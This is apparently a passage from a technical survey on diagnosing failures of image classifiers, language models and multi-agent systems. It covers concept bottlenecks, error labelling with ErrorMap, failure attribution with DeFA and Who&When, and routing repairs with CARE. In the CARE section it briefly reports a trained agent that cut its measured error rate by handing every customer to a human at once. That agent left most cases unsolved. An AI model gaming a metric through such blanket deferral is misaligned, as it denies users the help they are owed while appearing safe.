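
Here *c* is the model's probability that the concept is present. D(p ‖ q) measures how far the new probabilities p are from the old ones q. It is the sum of p · ln(p ÷ q) over the categories, and it is zero if nothing changes.

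Imagine a bottleneck version of the stop-sign detector. It gives "octagonal outline" a probability of 0.3, so the second part treats the outline as absent and puts the probability of a stop sign at 0.2. Setting the concept to absent changes nothing. Setting it to present raises the probability of a stop sign to 0.8, and

D = 0.8 · ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) + 0.2 · ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.83

The score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.83, or about 0.25. The model gives "red" a probability of 0.9, and setting it to absent lowers the stop-sign probability only from 0.2 to 0.15. "Red" scores less than 0.001, so the outline matters far more.

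The formula can overlook the model's most confident mistakes. If the model wrongly gave the outline a probability of only 0.01, the score would drop to about 0.008, although correcting the concept would help just as much.

*CB-SLICE* keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts for each category and clusters the errors by the model's confidence in those concepts. Like Domino, it fits a mixture of Gaussians. Two further terms favour clusters whose pictures share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts, so that each cluster captures one kind of mistake, such as taking a small bird for a medium-sized one. To explain a cluster, the method reuses the formula but replaces the predicted category with the probability that a picture belongs to the cluster. The highest-scoring concepts become the cluster's keywords. These keywords explain why a picture is in the cluster, which may not be why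 the model got it wrong.

In one cluster, the model mistook land birds for water birds, and a keyword was "medium size", which it had wrongly detected. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds. The model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the watery background alone is unlikely to explain the errors. A direct test of the keyword's role would be to set "medium size" to absent for these birds and count how many predictions become correct.

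The benchmark had four datasets with groups on which models were known to be weak, such as cats outdoors, blond men and rare pairs of digits. The table covers bottleneck models whose two parts were trained together. It shows how many of the ten most typical members of the best-matching cluster belonged to the known group, on average.

| Dataset | Domino | HiBug2 | *CB-SLICE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water birds | 62% | 25% | 83% |
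| Faces | 64% | 40% | 84% |
| Cats and dogs | 86% | 50% | 91% |
| Sums of two digits | 41% | 50% | 100% |

This is a strong result, but the comparison favours *CB-SLICE*. The concept lists included the attributes that define many of the known groups, such as the backgrounds and "blonde hair". *CB-SLICE* also used the true concept labels when clustering, which Domino did not. It made more clusters on some datasets (10 against 4 for the birds, and 15 against 4 for the digits), which gave it more chances of a good match.

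### When the concepts are right and the answer is wrong

*CB-SLICE* argues that if predictions depend on concepts, systematic errors "must originate from these concept predictions", but its own examples contradict this. One model was trained to add two digits, with only 25 examples of the pair (2, 2) compared with 250 for most other pairs. In one cluster, the model recognised both digits correctly but still gave the sum as 5. The error came from the second part of the model, which predicts the sum from the recognised digits and was trained on too few examples of this pair. Both bottleneck models got every (2, 2) picture in the validation set wrong.

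The two kinds of error need different repairs. The engineer can separate them by setting every concept to its true value and rerunning the second part. If the answer becomes correct, the model identified the concepts in the picture incorrectly. If it stays wrong, the model needs to learn a better rule for combining concepts, perhaps from more examples of the rare combination.

Most deployed networks have no bottleneck, so an engineer would have to train a new model with one, and its weaknesses may differ from the original's. On the known error groups in the benchmark, no bottleneck model was more accurate than the plain network, and some were much worse. The plain network recognised 76% of dogs indoors, while the two bottleneck models recognised 48% and 42%. Many of the errors that *CB-SLICE* explains may therefore not occur in the deployed network. *CB-SLICE* notes that developers can also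 build a bottleneck on top of an existing network, which would keep the analysis closer to the original.

### Testing concepts inside an ordinary network

In 2022, Abid and colleagues proposed conceptual counterfactual explanations, which need no bottleneck. From pictures with and without a concept, a program learns which direction in the network's internal activity corresponds to that concept. When the network misclassifies a picture, the program searches for a small set of concepts to strengthen or weaken so that the network gives the right answer. If the network missed a stop sign, for example, the program might find that strengthening "lettering" and weakening "snow" corrects the error.

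As with TCAV, someone has to think of the concepts first. A direction learned from snowy pictures may also capture brightness, which would bring back the confounding that the edited pictures removed. A strong enough push in an unrelated direction might also reverse the prediction, so the engineer should compare the result with pushes of the same size in random directions.

A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need a list of features made in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal activity from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. People or a language model then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Other researchers look for *circuits*, groups of connected components that together carry out one step of a computation.

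A researcher can run a counterfactual test inside the network by switching off a suspected feature, or copying in its value from a run that succeeded, and checking whether the error disappears. Copying values between runs is called activation patching. According to research cited by Orgad and colleagues, activation patching may show when a language model relies too much on a patient's demographic details in clinical predictions.

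They also describe what should happen if such an explanation is correct. Suppose a researcher claims to have found the part of a language model that compares two items when the model sorts a list. Changing that part should swap those two items in the output and leave the rest of the list alone. The model's unrelated abilities should remain intact, and the finding should hold for other inputs and preferably for other models. A change that helps the detector find covered signs but also makes it falsely report signs in snowy bushes would fail this test.

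### Comparing internal methods with simpler ones

A correct internal explanation can still be a poor tool for changing a model. In the 2025 benchmark AxBench, prompting and fine-tuning often worked better. If someone uses sparse autoencoder features to make a model refuse harmful requests, for example, Orgad and colleagues want evidence that this works better than a well-written prompt or a little fine-tuning.

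They reply to sceptics that ordinary tests can detect a failure but can't identify its source. Retraining is also expensive and may cause new problems, while changing the responsible component could leave everything else intact. But they describe such targeted repairs as "not yet fully practical", and concede that for many lines of research there is no decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives. Many studies of language models examine only the prediction of a single next word. Most methods need access to a model's weights, which companies often keep private. And a developer can't work out what to fix from a finding such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together".

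AxBench measured how well methods change behaviour, so it is weak evidence against using them for diagnosis. A feature could correctly identify why a model fails even if a prompt fixes the failure better. But simpler methods can also diagnose failures, and an internal method should have to outperform them.

The engineer's question about the lettering is an example. In the editing test, snow over part of the sign made the detector miss 90 signs it had found before. The engineer finds an internal feature that responds to the letters and copies its value from the run on each original picture into the run on the snowy copy. The detector then finds 54 of the 90 signs. When the engineer copies a random feature of similar strength instead, it finds only 6. The loss of the lettering therefore seems to account for more than half of these misses.

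The engineer can also test this idea with the image editor, without looking inside the network. The engineer makes two new copies of each of the 400 original pictures, one with snow over the letters and one with the same amount of snow over the red area and the rim. The detector misses 104 signs in the first set and 45 in the second, compared with 32 in the unedited pictures. This test leads to the same conclusion as the internal one, and is easier to run and to explain to the company. An internal test would be more valuable for a factor that is hard to edit in a picture. The engineer can now ask specifically for new training pictures of stop signs with snow over the letters.

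## Diagnosing failures of language models and agents

When the stop-sign detector fails, it misses one sign in one picture. A language model's wrong answer can be pages long, but a benchmark usually grades only the last line. The benchmark records the same error whether the model misread the question, chose the wrong formula, made an arithmetic mistake, or found the right answer but copied it incorrectly.

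An *agent* is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a search engine and reading what they return. Some systems have several agents that pass work to one another. A run may have over a hundred steps, and if it fails, the fault can lie in the model, its written instructions, a tool or the software that connects them. *Failure attribution* means identifying the step or component responsible for a failed run.

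Some parts of diagnosis are easier with language models and agents than with image models. The reasoning is in words, and an engineer can often go back to a step, change one thing and let the model continue from there.

### Labelling wrong answers

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, use one language model to label the wrong answers of others. ErrorMap is the method, and ErrorAtlas is the list of error types it produced. For each wrong answer, the analyst model gets the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It then

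1. lists what a correct solution needs, such as a formula or a step of reasoning
2. checks the wrong answer against each item, quoting from it as evidence
3. picks out the first major error, because later steps often go wrong as a consequence
4. writes a short summary and a label, such as "Incomplete solution set".

The second stage turns thousands of labels into categories. The analyst reads a batch of labels with their frequencies, proposes up to 25 categories, revises them as it reads more batches, and reviews the final list. It assigns every error to one category and can repeat the process inside a category to form subcategories.

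ErrorAtlas groups model errors into 17 categories, based on roughly 7,000 failures. These were a sample of about a tenth of the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets, which covered general knowledge, medicine, tables, code and tool use. The most common category was "missing required element" (15.6%), for answers that left out something the question asked for, and it occurred in 82 of the 83 models. Misunderstood task requirements came next (11.5%), then errors of logic (9.1%). Computation errors made up 8.5%.

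They also looked at three hard benchmarks, two of which mainly test reasoning. They estimate that about 44% of the errors there had little to do with reasoning and were more technical, such as mistakes in computation or counting. If so, a low score on a reasoning test is a poor guide to what a developer should fix. But the estimate depends on what counts as a "computation error".

In one of ErrorMap's own examples, a model had to count the regions into which nine planes divide space, and it answered 166 instead of 48. ErrorMap classified this as a computation error. According to the analyst's summary, however, the model had used a formula that holds only for planes in general position, which these were not. That is a false assumption, and a calculator would not have corrected it. The summary may also be incomplete, because the standard formula, 1 + n + C(n, 2) + C(n, 3), gives 130 for nine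 planes. The model therefore either made another mistake or used a different formula.

A label can also cover two faults. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to find all positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. It found 10, 10 and 1 in all three orders, then gave only one order in its final answer. It had also stopped searching at a = 10 without ruling out smaller values. "Incomplete solution set" describes both faults, but only the first made the answer wrong, because no other solutions exist. Telling the model to repeat every solution in the last line would probably have fixed the answer.

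"Computation error" therefore describes what the answer looks like. Like the earlier observation that many of the misses are in snow, it helps in deciding where to look, but it has the same gap in evidence because ErrorMap labels only failures. "Incomplete reasoning", for example, accounts for 5% of failures, but correct answers may skip steps just as often.

Most of the evidence that the labels are accurate comes from another language model used as a judge. Given an error, its assigned category and one random alternative, the judge chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This test is easy because guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often obviously wrong. The judge also accepted 91% of the analyses of individual answers.

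In a harder check, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the analyst's prompt and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, each pair describing the same wrong answer under two wordings. In 25 pairs, the labels named different errors. Some of these may be two valid descriptions of the same mistake, but a developer who acts on a single label should expect it to depend partly on the prompt's wording.

The categories are more stable than the labels. A second run with a reworded prompt and a larger sample reproduced 88% of the categories, but a smaller model with half the original sample reproduced only 52%. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the share of errors in each category was similar to what people had found by hand for GPT-4o. These shares can match even when many individual labels are wrong, if the mistakes cancel out.

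ErrorMap mostly treats the benchmark's scores as correct. For example, when given the medical question "what does tasmar contain", GPT-4o answered that Tasmar is the drug tolcapone and explained its use in Parkinson's disease. The reference answer also listed 13 inactive ingredients, such as talc and titanium dioxide, so ErrorMap recorded the error as a missing list, although a human reviewer might have faulted the question instead.

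### Testing a suspected cause before retraining

*ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns such labels into falsifiable claims. Its system lets an agent improve a small language model on a chosen task within 24 hours, using the equivalent of eight GPUs. Before each round of training, the agent must decide what to fix, and a wrong decision wastes hours.

In one run, the agent noticed that 4% of the model's outputs were cut off before the end. It trained the model to write shorter answers, and accuracy fell. Ng's ceiling would have been a warning, because correcting every cut-off answer could have added at most 4 percentage points. The agent could also have tested the effect of the cutoff directly by letting those answers finish and checking whether they were correct.

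The system now requires such a test whenever a cause is uncertain. There are two kinds.

- If the suspected cause is a setting, such as the length limit, the prompt format or the program that reads off the final answer, the agent removes it and reruns the failed examples.
- If the suspected cause is a lack of ability, the agent draws up to eight answers to each failed question and checks whether any is correct.

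An example counts as recovered only if the model now gets it right. It isn't enough for the symptom to disappear, as when a truncated answer reaches its end and is still wrong. The impact of a problem *p* is then

I(p) = Σ wₓ · rₓ, summed over the tested failures *x* that the agent attributes to *p*

where wₓ is the weight of the example in the final score, and rₓ is 1 if it recovered and 0 if it didn't.

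In a hypothetical test of 1,000 equally weighted questions, 60 of the model's answers are cut off, and the grading program can't read the format of 30 others. A longer output limit would recover 5 of the 60, and a better grading program would recover 25 of the 30. Truncation is twice as common, but improving the grading program would raise the score by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for raising the limit.

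The formula can underrate large problems because the agent tests at most 64 failures per problem and the sum leaves out the rest. If a problem caused 400 failures and half were recoverable, it would score about 32. A problem with 40 failures, all recoverable, would score 40 and rank higher, although fixing it would correct only a fifth as many answers. Multiplying the recovery rate by the problem's total number of failures would avoid this.

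Repeated sampling needs a control too. On a multiple-choice question with ten options, a model that guesses eight times has a 57% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. Its "recovery" would then show nothing about hidden ability. (Many of the tasks ran at a setting where the model always gives the same answer. Repeated sampling is pointless there, and the system relies on changing the settings.)

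To see whether a change does harm, the agent also reruns up to 16 questions that the model had answered correctly. This check reliably catches only large effects, because a change that breaks one correct answer in ten would leave all 16 answers correct about 19% of the time.

Yao and colleagues measured how much the diagnosis contributes by removing parts of it. They tested each version in two complete runs on six tasks, using the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B-Instruct.

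| Version of the system | Average score on six tasks |
|---|---|
| Model before any training | 47.4% |
| Full system | 59.0% |
| Problems ranked by number of errors instead of recoveries | 56.9% |
| No structured diagnosis, only a summary of the test results | 51.9% |

Without the structured diagnosis, the system lost over 7 of the 11.6 points it had gained. The records from a set of mathematics problems suggest a reason. The full system changed its training data in each round, while the version without diagnosis trained once on general problems and spent the next two rounds adjusting how strongly to apply the result. Ranking by recoveries added less, 2 points, but it helped on all six tasks. Each version had only two runs. The versions also went on to choose different data and training methods, so the comparison measures the whole effect of the diagnosis and can't isolate the effect of the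 recovery test.

They call a recovery "diagnostic evidence" and caution that it doesn't establish a unique cause or guarantee that training will help. For instance, a new prompt format may make an answer readable but also change how the model reasons.

### The step that decided a failed run

Diagnosing an agent's failure also means finding where its run went wrong. In the invented example, the car maker has two agents work out the detector's miss rate in snow. At step 4, a tool returns a table with one column for all pictures and one for snowy pictures. At step 6, the first agent reads the wrong column. At step 9, it calculates a miss rate of 8%. At step 12, the second agent, whose job is to check the work, approves it. The final report gives 8% instead of the correct 18%.

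The error is visible only in the report, but the calculation at step 9 was correct for the numbers it used. Researchers look for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, express this as a formula. For a failed run T, the decisive step is

k = min { j : there is a replacement s′ⱼ for which R(T, j, s′ⱼ) succeeds }

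Here R keeps the steps before *j*, replaces step *j* with s′ⱼ, and has the agent generate new steps from there. In the example, correcting step 6 would lead to the right report, and the earlier steps need no correction, so k = 6.

The formula does not require step *j* to be wrong. Suppose someone replaced a harmless remark at step 2 with "Remember to use the snowy column". The run would probably succeed, and the formula would then attribute the failure to step 2. Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring the replacement to be about as detailed as the original step. In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) remove it by looking for the earliest *erroneous* step whose correction would make the run succeed.

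Agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice, so a single success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction helped. The run might have succeeded the second time without it. The engineer should restart the run from step 6 several times with the mistake left in and several times with it corrected. If three of ten runs succeed with the mistake and nine of ten succeed without it, the correction clearly matters.

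Restarting from every step of a long run takes a lot of computation. The method of Zhu and colleagues saves work by having the same model retry the task until it succeeds, then comparing the successful run with the failed one. A language model matches the steps that do the same thing in both runs and records which earlier steps each one depends on. The method then works backward from the end of the successful run until it reaches a step that both runs share. It tests corrections to the steps where the failed run diverged after that point, and moves further back if none of them works.

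This shortcut can miss an earlier step that also meets the definition, because the search starts near the end and stops at the first correction that works.

### How often current methods find it

The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Its creators tried three ways of asking a language model to find that step: showing it the whole run at once, going through the run step by step, and using a binary search to repeatedly narrow down the part that contains the mistake. Even large models did poorly, as Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*.

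Newer models alone have not solved the problem. Deng and colleagues repeated the three approaches with models from 2026 and compared them with several later methods. These included their own method, DeFA, and ErrorProbe, which traces backwards from visible symptoms. They also used 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a 2026 benchmark whose creators inserted the errors. The table gives the results with GLM-5.2, the model that DeFA did best with.

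| Method | Exact step, Who&When | Within one step, Who&When | Exact step, Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 69.7% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Binary search | 31.5% | 44.6% | 64.3% |
| ErrorProbe | 43.5% | 51.6% | 70.3% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 80.3% |

DeFA first works out how the steps in a run depend on each other. Some links follow from the way the agents communicate, such as a tool request and its result. Others depend on meaning, such as a calculation that uses a number from an earlier page. It then splits a long run into segments and reads each one in full alongside summaries of the rest. It lists suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and asks a language model to choose the decisive step.

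In one run from the benchmark, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. They answered five instead of six. A browsing agent had retrieved a correct ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth, and included *Wonder Woman 1984*, which was just below it. The wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, as the annotators had.

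The benefit seems to come from the links between steps. When Deng and colleagues removed the links that show how errors spread but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

However, accuracy depends more on the benchmark than on the method. A model shown the whole run finds the exact step where the error occurred 18% of the time on Who&When and 70% on Who&When Pro. The Pro figure may be higher because inserted errors stand out more than natural ones, and because some Pro runs have more than one accepted answer. Engineers diagnosing natural failures in their own agents should probably expect accuracy closer to the lower figure, especially on long runs. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time.

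The whole-run approach named a step right next to the annotated one in another 29% of the Who&When runs. Some of these may be mistakes in counting steps, and others may be cases where two neighbouring steps are about equally to blame.

Finding the step where a run went wrong is easier than naming the kind of error. On Who&When Pro, DeFA found the right step in 80% of runs but chose the right error category in 41%. The low category accuracy is another reason to be cautious about labels like those in ErrorAtlas.

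Zheng and colleagues prompted twelve models directly, going through the runs step by step. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on short runs, which averaged 9 steps, finding the exact step in 52% of them. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on longer runs, which averaged 29 steps, with 39%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so the second figure could easily be off by 18 points in either direction. Neither figure is directly comparable with DeFA's.

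Their main finding is about small open models, which did far worse when prompted. For seven of these, the researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity at each step and scores how likely the step is to be the decisive one. On the short runs, the models found the right step in 11% to 24% of cases with their best prompts, while the probes found it in 37% to 48%. The researchers conclude that the models' internal activity contains information about the failure that doesn't appear in their answers.

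Training could also explain part of the gap. The probes learned from runs with the decisive step marked, while the prompted models did not, so a probe could have picked up where annotators tend to place the blame, such as on a certain kind of agent. The researchers then tried to make the models use the information. They found the parts of each network that pay most attention to the decisive step, and fed the step those parts picked out into the parts that write the answer. This method beat the best prompt for all seven models on both sets, reaching 22% to 38% on the short runs, although it too needed marked runs to find the right parts of the network.

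DeFA predicts from the record of a run, without restarting the agents, whether correcting a step would have made the run succeed. An engineer can check this prediction by restarting the run with the step corrected. DeFA identifies the decisive step in 53% of the Who&When runs, but the annotated step is among its final candidates in 83%, so testing each candidate this way could find the decisive step considerably more often.

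Some evidence suggests that the diagnoses are useful as they are. Deng and colleagues gave them to Trace2Skill, a program that writes instructions for an agent based on its earlier runs. The agents' accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher with DeFA's diagnoses than with the program's own failure analysis in all four combinations of model and starting instructions.

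### When more than one correction would work

In the car maker's run, the report would also have been right if the second agent had noticed the wrong column at step 12. Either correction would have been enough, so people can reasonably disagree about which step to mark. Zhu and colleagues choose the earliest step by convention and treat later ones as consequences. DeFA compares how directly each candidate explains the failure and how strong the evidence is, so it might choose step 12 instead. A benchmark that accepts only one answer would count one of these choices as wrong.

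It is more useful for the company to know which correction would prevent more failures. If the first agent misreads a column once in a hundred runs and the second approves everything it sees, repairing the second would also prevent many other kinds of failure, even though it is never the earliest to go wrong. To find out which correction matters more, the engineer has to record every sufficient correction in many failed runs and count how often each component appears.

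Some runs have the opposite problem, where no single correction fixes them. Suppose the agents must report the gap between two miss rates, and they misread both. Correcting only one reading leaves the gap wrong, so the formula returns no step, unless the agents happen to get the other reading right when they continue. As with the obstacles in the driving simulator, the engineer would have to look for the smallest set of corrections that makes the run succeed.

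### Deciding which component to repair

Even if step 6 is the right place, the first agent may not be at fault. The tool might have put the wrong headings on the columns, or the agent's instructions might have said to use the first column. Retraining the model would be a mistake in either case because it might teach the model to ignore correct headings too.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this distinction for a customer-service agent. The agent handles complaints about missing items, late orders and similar problems for a food-delivery platform in seven regions. The company was replacing GPT-5.4 with its own smaller 31-billion-parameter model and wanted that model to learn from its failures.

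An outside language model inspects the agent's conversations, because a model that judged itself might reinforce its own mistakes. One stage analyses a suspicious conversation, and an independent reviewer challenges the analysis. Neither sees which version of the agent was involved or how earlier checks rated the conversation. The system confirms a failure only if it has complete evidence and can identify a specific turn where the agent went wrong. Otherwise, the case stays inconclusive.

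Each confirmed failure then goes to one of five destinations.

| Cause | Evidence | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The instructions and tools were sound, and the wrong decision is reproducible | Train the model on a corrected decision |
| Instructions | The policy or prompt is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Rewrite it |
| Tools and connecting software | A request had the wrong format or went to the wrong place | Repair the software |
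| Inspection | The evidence doesn't support the verdict, or reviewers disagree | Adjust the inspection and discard the label |
| Infrastructure | A timeout, a missing file or a failed attempt to save data | Restore the service and record no judgement of the agent |

Where feasible, the system uses *controlled replay*, which applies the counterfactual test to components. It runs the same case again and changes only the model, only the instructions or only the tools. For the car maker's run, the engineer could correct the column headings and restart from step 4 with everything else unchanged. If the agent now reads the right column nearly every time, and a different model makes the original mistake with the old headings, it is the tool that needs repair.

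If a replay isn't possible or doesn't separate the causes, the system can record several causes or mark the cause as unknown. Jiang and colleagues warn that a failure after a change in the instructions is not necessarily due to that change, and that a lack of similar training examples does not by itself explain a model's mistake.

When a case contains several errors, the earliest one determines who receives the case. For example, if a tool returned bad data and the model later made mistakes, the case goes to the people responsible for the tool, because the model's later decisions relied on false information. This rule is cautious, but it may hide mistakes the model would have made even with correct data.

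When the model is at fault, another language model writes a corrected version of the first wrong decision, using only what the agent could have known at that moment. In one example, the agent told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food, although a tool had returned only "not picked up". The correction may remove that unsupported claim but may not add the order's true status if it became known only later, since this would teach the model to state things it can't know. A separate check must approve the correction, and the system also tests whether the model repeats the original mistake when given the same input.

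The company ran five rounds of this process. After each round, it tested the new model on the same 559 simulated cases and used the inspection system to look for bad ones. The rate of confirmed bad cases fell from 6.42% before the first round to 1.97% after the fifth, or from about 36 cases to 11. GPT-5.4's rate on the same test was 4.60%.

The fall from 36 to 11 is too large to be due to chance in which cases were in the test, but it wasn't steady. The rate dropped to 4.35% after the first round and stayed between 4.1% and 4.7% for the next three, a difference of only three or four cases. The other large drop came in the last round, when the company trained the model on 280 corrected decisions. The share of cases the model handled successfully also fell in that round, from 95.2% to 94.1%.

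The result doesn't isolate the effect of finding the right cause, because engineers repaired the software around the model between versions and some of the improvement may come from those repairs. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but don't report how often the attribution was correct. The inspection may also miss bad cases, so the rates are lower limits.

A model can have a low rate of bad cases and still perform poorly. One alternative training method produced a model with a rate of 1.88%, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. The model had learned to hand customers over to a human in its first reply, which left it few chances to make a mistake.

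Jiang and colleagues also compared several ways of training on the corrections, but every version used corrections that had been through the attribution step. A direct test of that step would train two copies of the same model with the surrounding software fixed. One copy would train on corrections for every confirmed failure, and the other on the same number of corrections for failures attributed to the model.

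## Choosing a repair and checking that it worked

The engineer now has a fairly specific explanation. Snow on a stop sign hides the lettering, and the detector's training set contains only 30 partly covered signs. Adding pictures of covered signs is the obvious repair only if the engineer accepts that explanation.

In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) asked 31 people with experience developing models how they would deal with an error. Each participant imagined working on two products, an app that identifies birds and a program that advises a bank on loans. For each product, they saw one of the model's errors and the training examples most closely linked to it. They could also see the effect of removing those examples, changing their labels or giving them ten times as much weight.

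No action was clearly preferred. Of the 61 choices, 39% were for extra weight, 38% for removal and 23% for new labels, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The written answers showed that people disagreed because they chose an action to suit the cause they suspected. Those who thought the training pictures were too alike often proposed collecting or generating more varied ones. Other suspected causes included wrong labels, an unfinished training run and two classes that look similar.

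Nguyen and colleagues recruited participants through contacts and social media, and the debugging tool was a mock-up. They didn't check whether participants' suspicions were correct. Some participants tried every setting and submitted the one with the largest gain, which risks picking a change that helped only by chance.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| Suspected cause | Repair | Evidence that justifies it | Main cost | When it misfires |
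|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples of some kind | Collect or generate more | Changing the factor produces the error, and the factor is rare in training | Finding and labelling examples, retraining | The task stays hard with more data, or any extra data would have helped as much |
| Wrong training labels | Correct the labels or drop the examples | People confirm wrong labels on training examples that resemble the errors | Reviewers' time, retraining | Reviewers drop examples that are correct but difficult |
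| A spurious correlation | Give more weight to examples that break it, or retrain only the last layer | Changing the irrelevant feature changes the answer, and the network also represents the right feature | Labelling the examples that break it | Such examples hardly exist, or the model turns to another irrelevant feature |
| A faulty component inside the network | Edit its weights | Changing the component corrects the errors and leaves other answers alone | Access to the weights, specialists' time | A different place in the network would have been better to edit |
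| Wrong instructions or a broken tool | Change the prompt or the tool | Replays with only that part changed succeed much more often | Usually small, because nobody has to retrain the model | The change spoils answers that were right |
| Unknown, or no repair is ready | Restrict use | A confirmed performance gap in conditions the system can recognise | Lost service | The system doesn't recognise the conditions |

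Restricting use needs the least evidence, because a company can do it without knowing the cause of the failure. Attaoui and colleagues note that safety standards such as ISO 26262 require developers to identify situations in which a system might be unsafe and design countermeasures, such as adding a different type of sensor. But a detector that misses a covered sign can't report that the sign is covered, so the car maker would have to restrict driving in all snow, even though the detector does about as well as usual on the uncovered signs in snowy pictures.

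Retraining only the last layer takes little compute, but it works only if the rest of the network already computes the right features. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tried it on two networks. The first was pretrained on ImageNet and then learned to tell land birds from water birds, in pictures where the background and a watermark usually matched the label. Alavi retrained its last layer on edited pictures in which these clues no longer matched the label. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 66.5% to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. The second network learned from scratch to tell cats from dogs, in pictures with four artificial clues. Retraining its last layer gave only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network, because the network had never learned to represent the animals. If retraining the last layer fails, this therefore suggests that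 the network lacks a feature and needs further training.

Extra weight can't replace missing examples either. If the engineer gives the 30 covered signs ten times their normal weight, they count as much as 300 signs, but the training data still contains only 30. In the cat and dog test, the rarest combinations of clues were almost absent from the training data, and three standard methods that rely on labelled groups reached only 0.2% to 43.6% accuracy on the hardest group.

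An image editor can supply the missing examples, but the labels must still be correct after the edit. Alavi deliberately swapped the bird for one of the other kind in some of the edited pictures and kept the old label. When 5% of the pictures were mislabeled this way, accuracy on the hardest group fell from 93.4% to 63.4% for a network trained to ignore the background but not the watermark. A network trained to ignore both tolerated more bad edits.

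Less evidence supports editing weights. Attaoui and colleagues review one method that adjusts a network's weights and then retrains it, and they report that it improves accuracy by less than 2%. The language-model study described at the start found that the layers where a fact seems to be stored are a poor guide to where to edit it.

### How much random data achieves

Adding data often helps even without a diagnosis, so Chen and colleagues compared three ways of choosing new training pictures: from the model's worst slices according to HiBug2, from its worst slices according to the earlier HiBug, or at random. The table gives averages over five runs, on scales from 0 to 1.

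| Task | New pictures | Before | Random | HiBug | HiBug2 | Random data's share of HiBug2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears | 500 | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.839 | 63% |
| Locating joints | about 1,240 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.839 | 41% |
| Detecting objects | 500 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.683 | 13% |

HiBug2's pictures produced a gain of 5.9 points on the bears, but random pictures produced 3.7, so without the random column a developer would give HiBug2 too much credit. For object detection, random data did almost nothing, so the choice of pictures mattered far more. On the bears, HiBug beat random data by 1.5 points and HiBug2 added another 0.7. Most of the benefit over random data there seems to come from choosing weak groups, and less from describing them better. Chen and colleagues don't report how much the five runs varied, so HiBug2's extra 0.7 points may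 be luck.

Hedderich and colleagues ran a similar comparison with PREMISE, their program for finding word patterns in errors, on a network that tags names in text. The tagger's F1 score was 0.93 on the dataset it had learned from, but only 0.61 on a second dataset with a wider range of topics. For each of the 50 best patterns, they drew five sentences containing it from the second dataset's training portion, then trained the tagger further on these sentences. This raised the score to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for random sentences. Over 20 repetitions with different draws, the standard errors were only 0.003 and 0.005, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

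It is less clear what this shows about the tagger, because some of the patterns came from differences in labelling. For instance, the two datasets label "Wall Street" and the possessive "'s" differently, and the second includes Bible passages in which nobody had labelled the names. A tagger can improve its score by learning these conventions without getting better at recognising names. The patterns were useful for choosing sentences, whether or not they describe a weakness in the tagger.

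Choosing examples just because the model gets them wrong may not help. In another baseline, Attaoui and colleagues labelled random pictures, kept only the network's errors and repeated them until the set was large enough for retraining. On four of the six tasks, this did slightly worse than adding random pictures, including those the network got right. Perhaps the repeated errors had too little variety.

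The random control shows whether the choice of pictures mattered, but not whether the new pictures helped for the stated reason. Pictures of snow-covered signs also contain snow and winter light, and either might be responsible. To test the explanation, the engineer needs a closer control, such as 500 snowy pictures with the whole sign visible. If those help just as much, covered lettering was not the reason.

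Alavi's work shows how much depends on a closely matched control. One program in the paper tests whether a classifier relies on a feature by editing that feature and comparing the change in output with the change from harmless edits. When the harmless edits were simple pixel-level changes, the program wrongly classified 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type, as real shortcuts. Alavi then used placebos as the control, and none were wrongly classified.

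### When one repair causes another failure

Chen and colleagues checked how repairing one slice affects other groups. Their bear classifier recognised only half of the white, sitting teddy bears in the validation set. They trained it further on 20 new pictures of such bears and measured accuracy again.

| Pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Error slices that share one of these tags | 84.0% | 86.2% |
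| Error slices that share neither | 82.9% | 79.1% |

The improvement in overlapping slices suggests that several slices can share one fault, so 1,000 slices may reflect fewer than 1,000 bugs. Chen and colleagues think the decline elsewhere is probably due to overfitting to the 20 pictures. The exact size of the gain is unreliable because this was a single experiment without a control, and the percentages are consistent with a slice of only 16 pictures.

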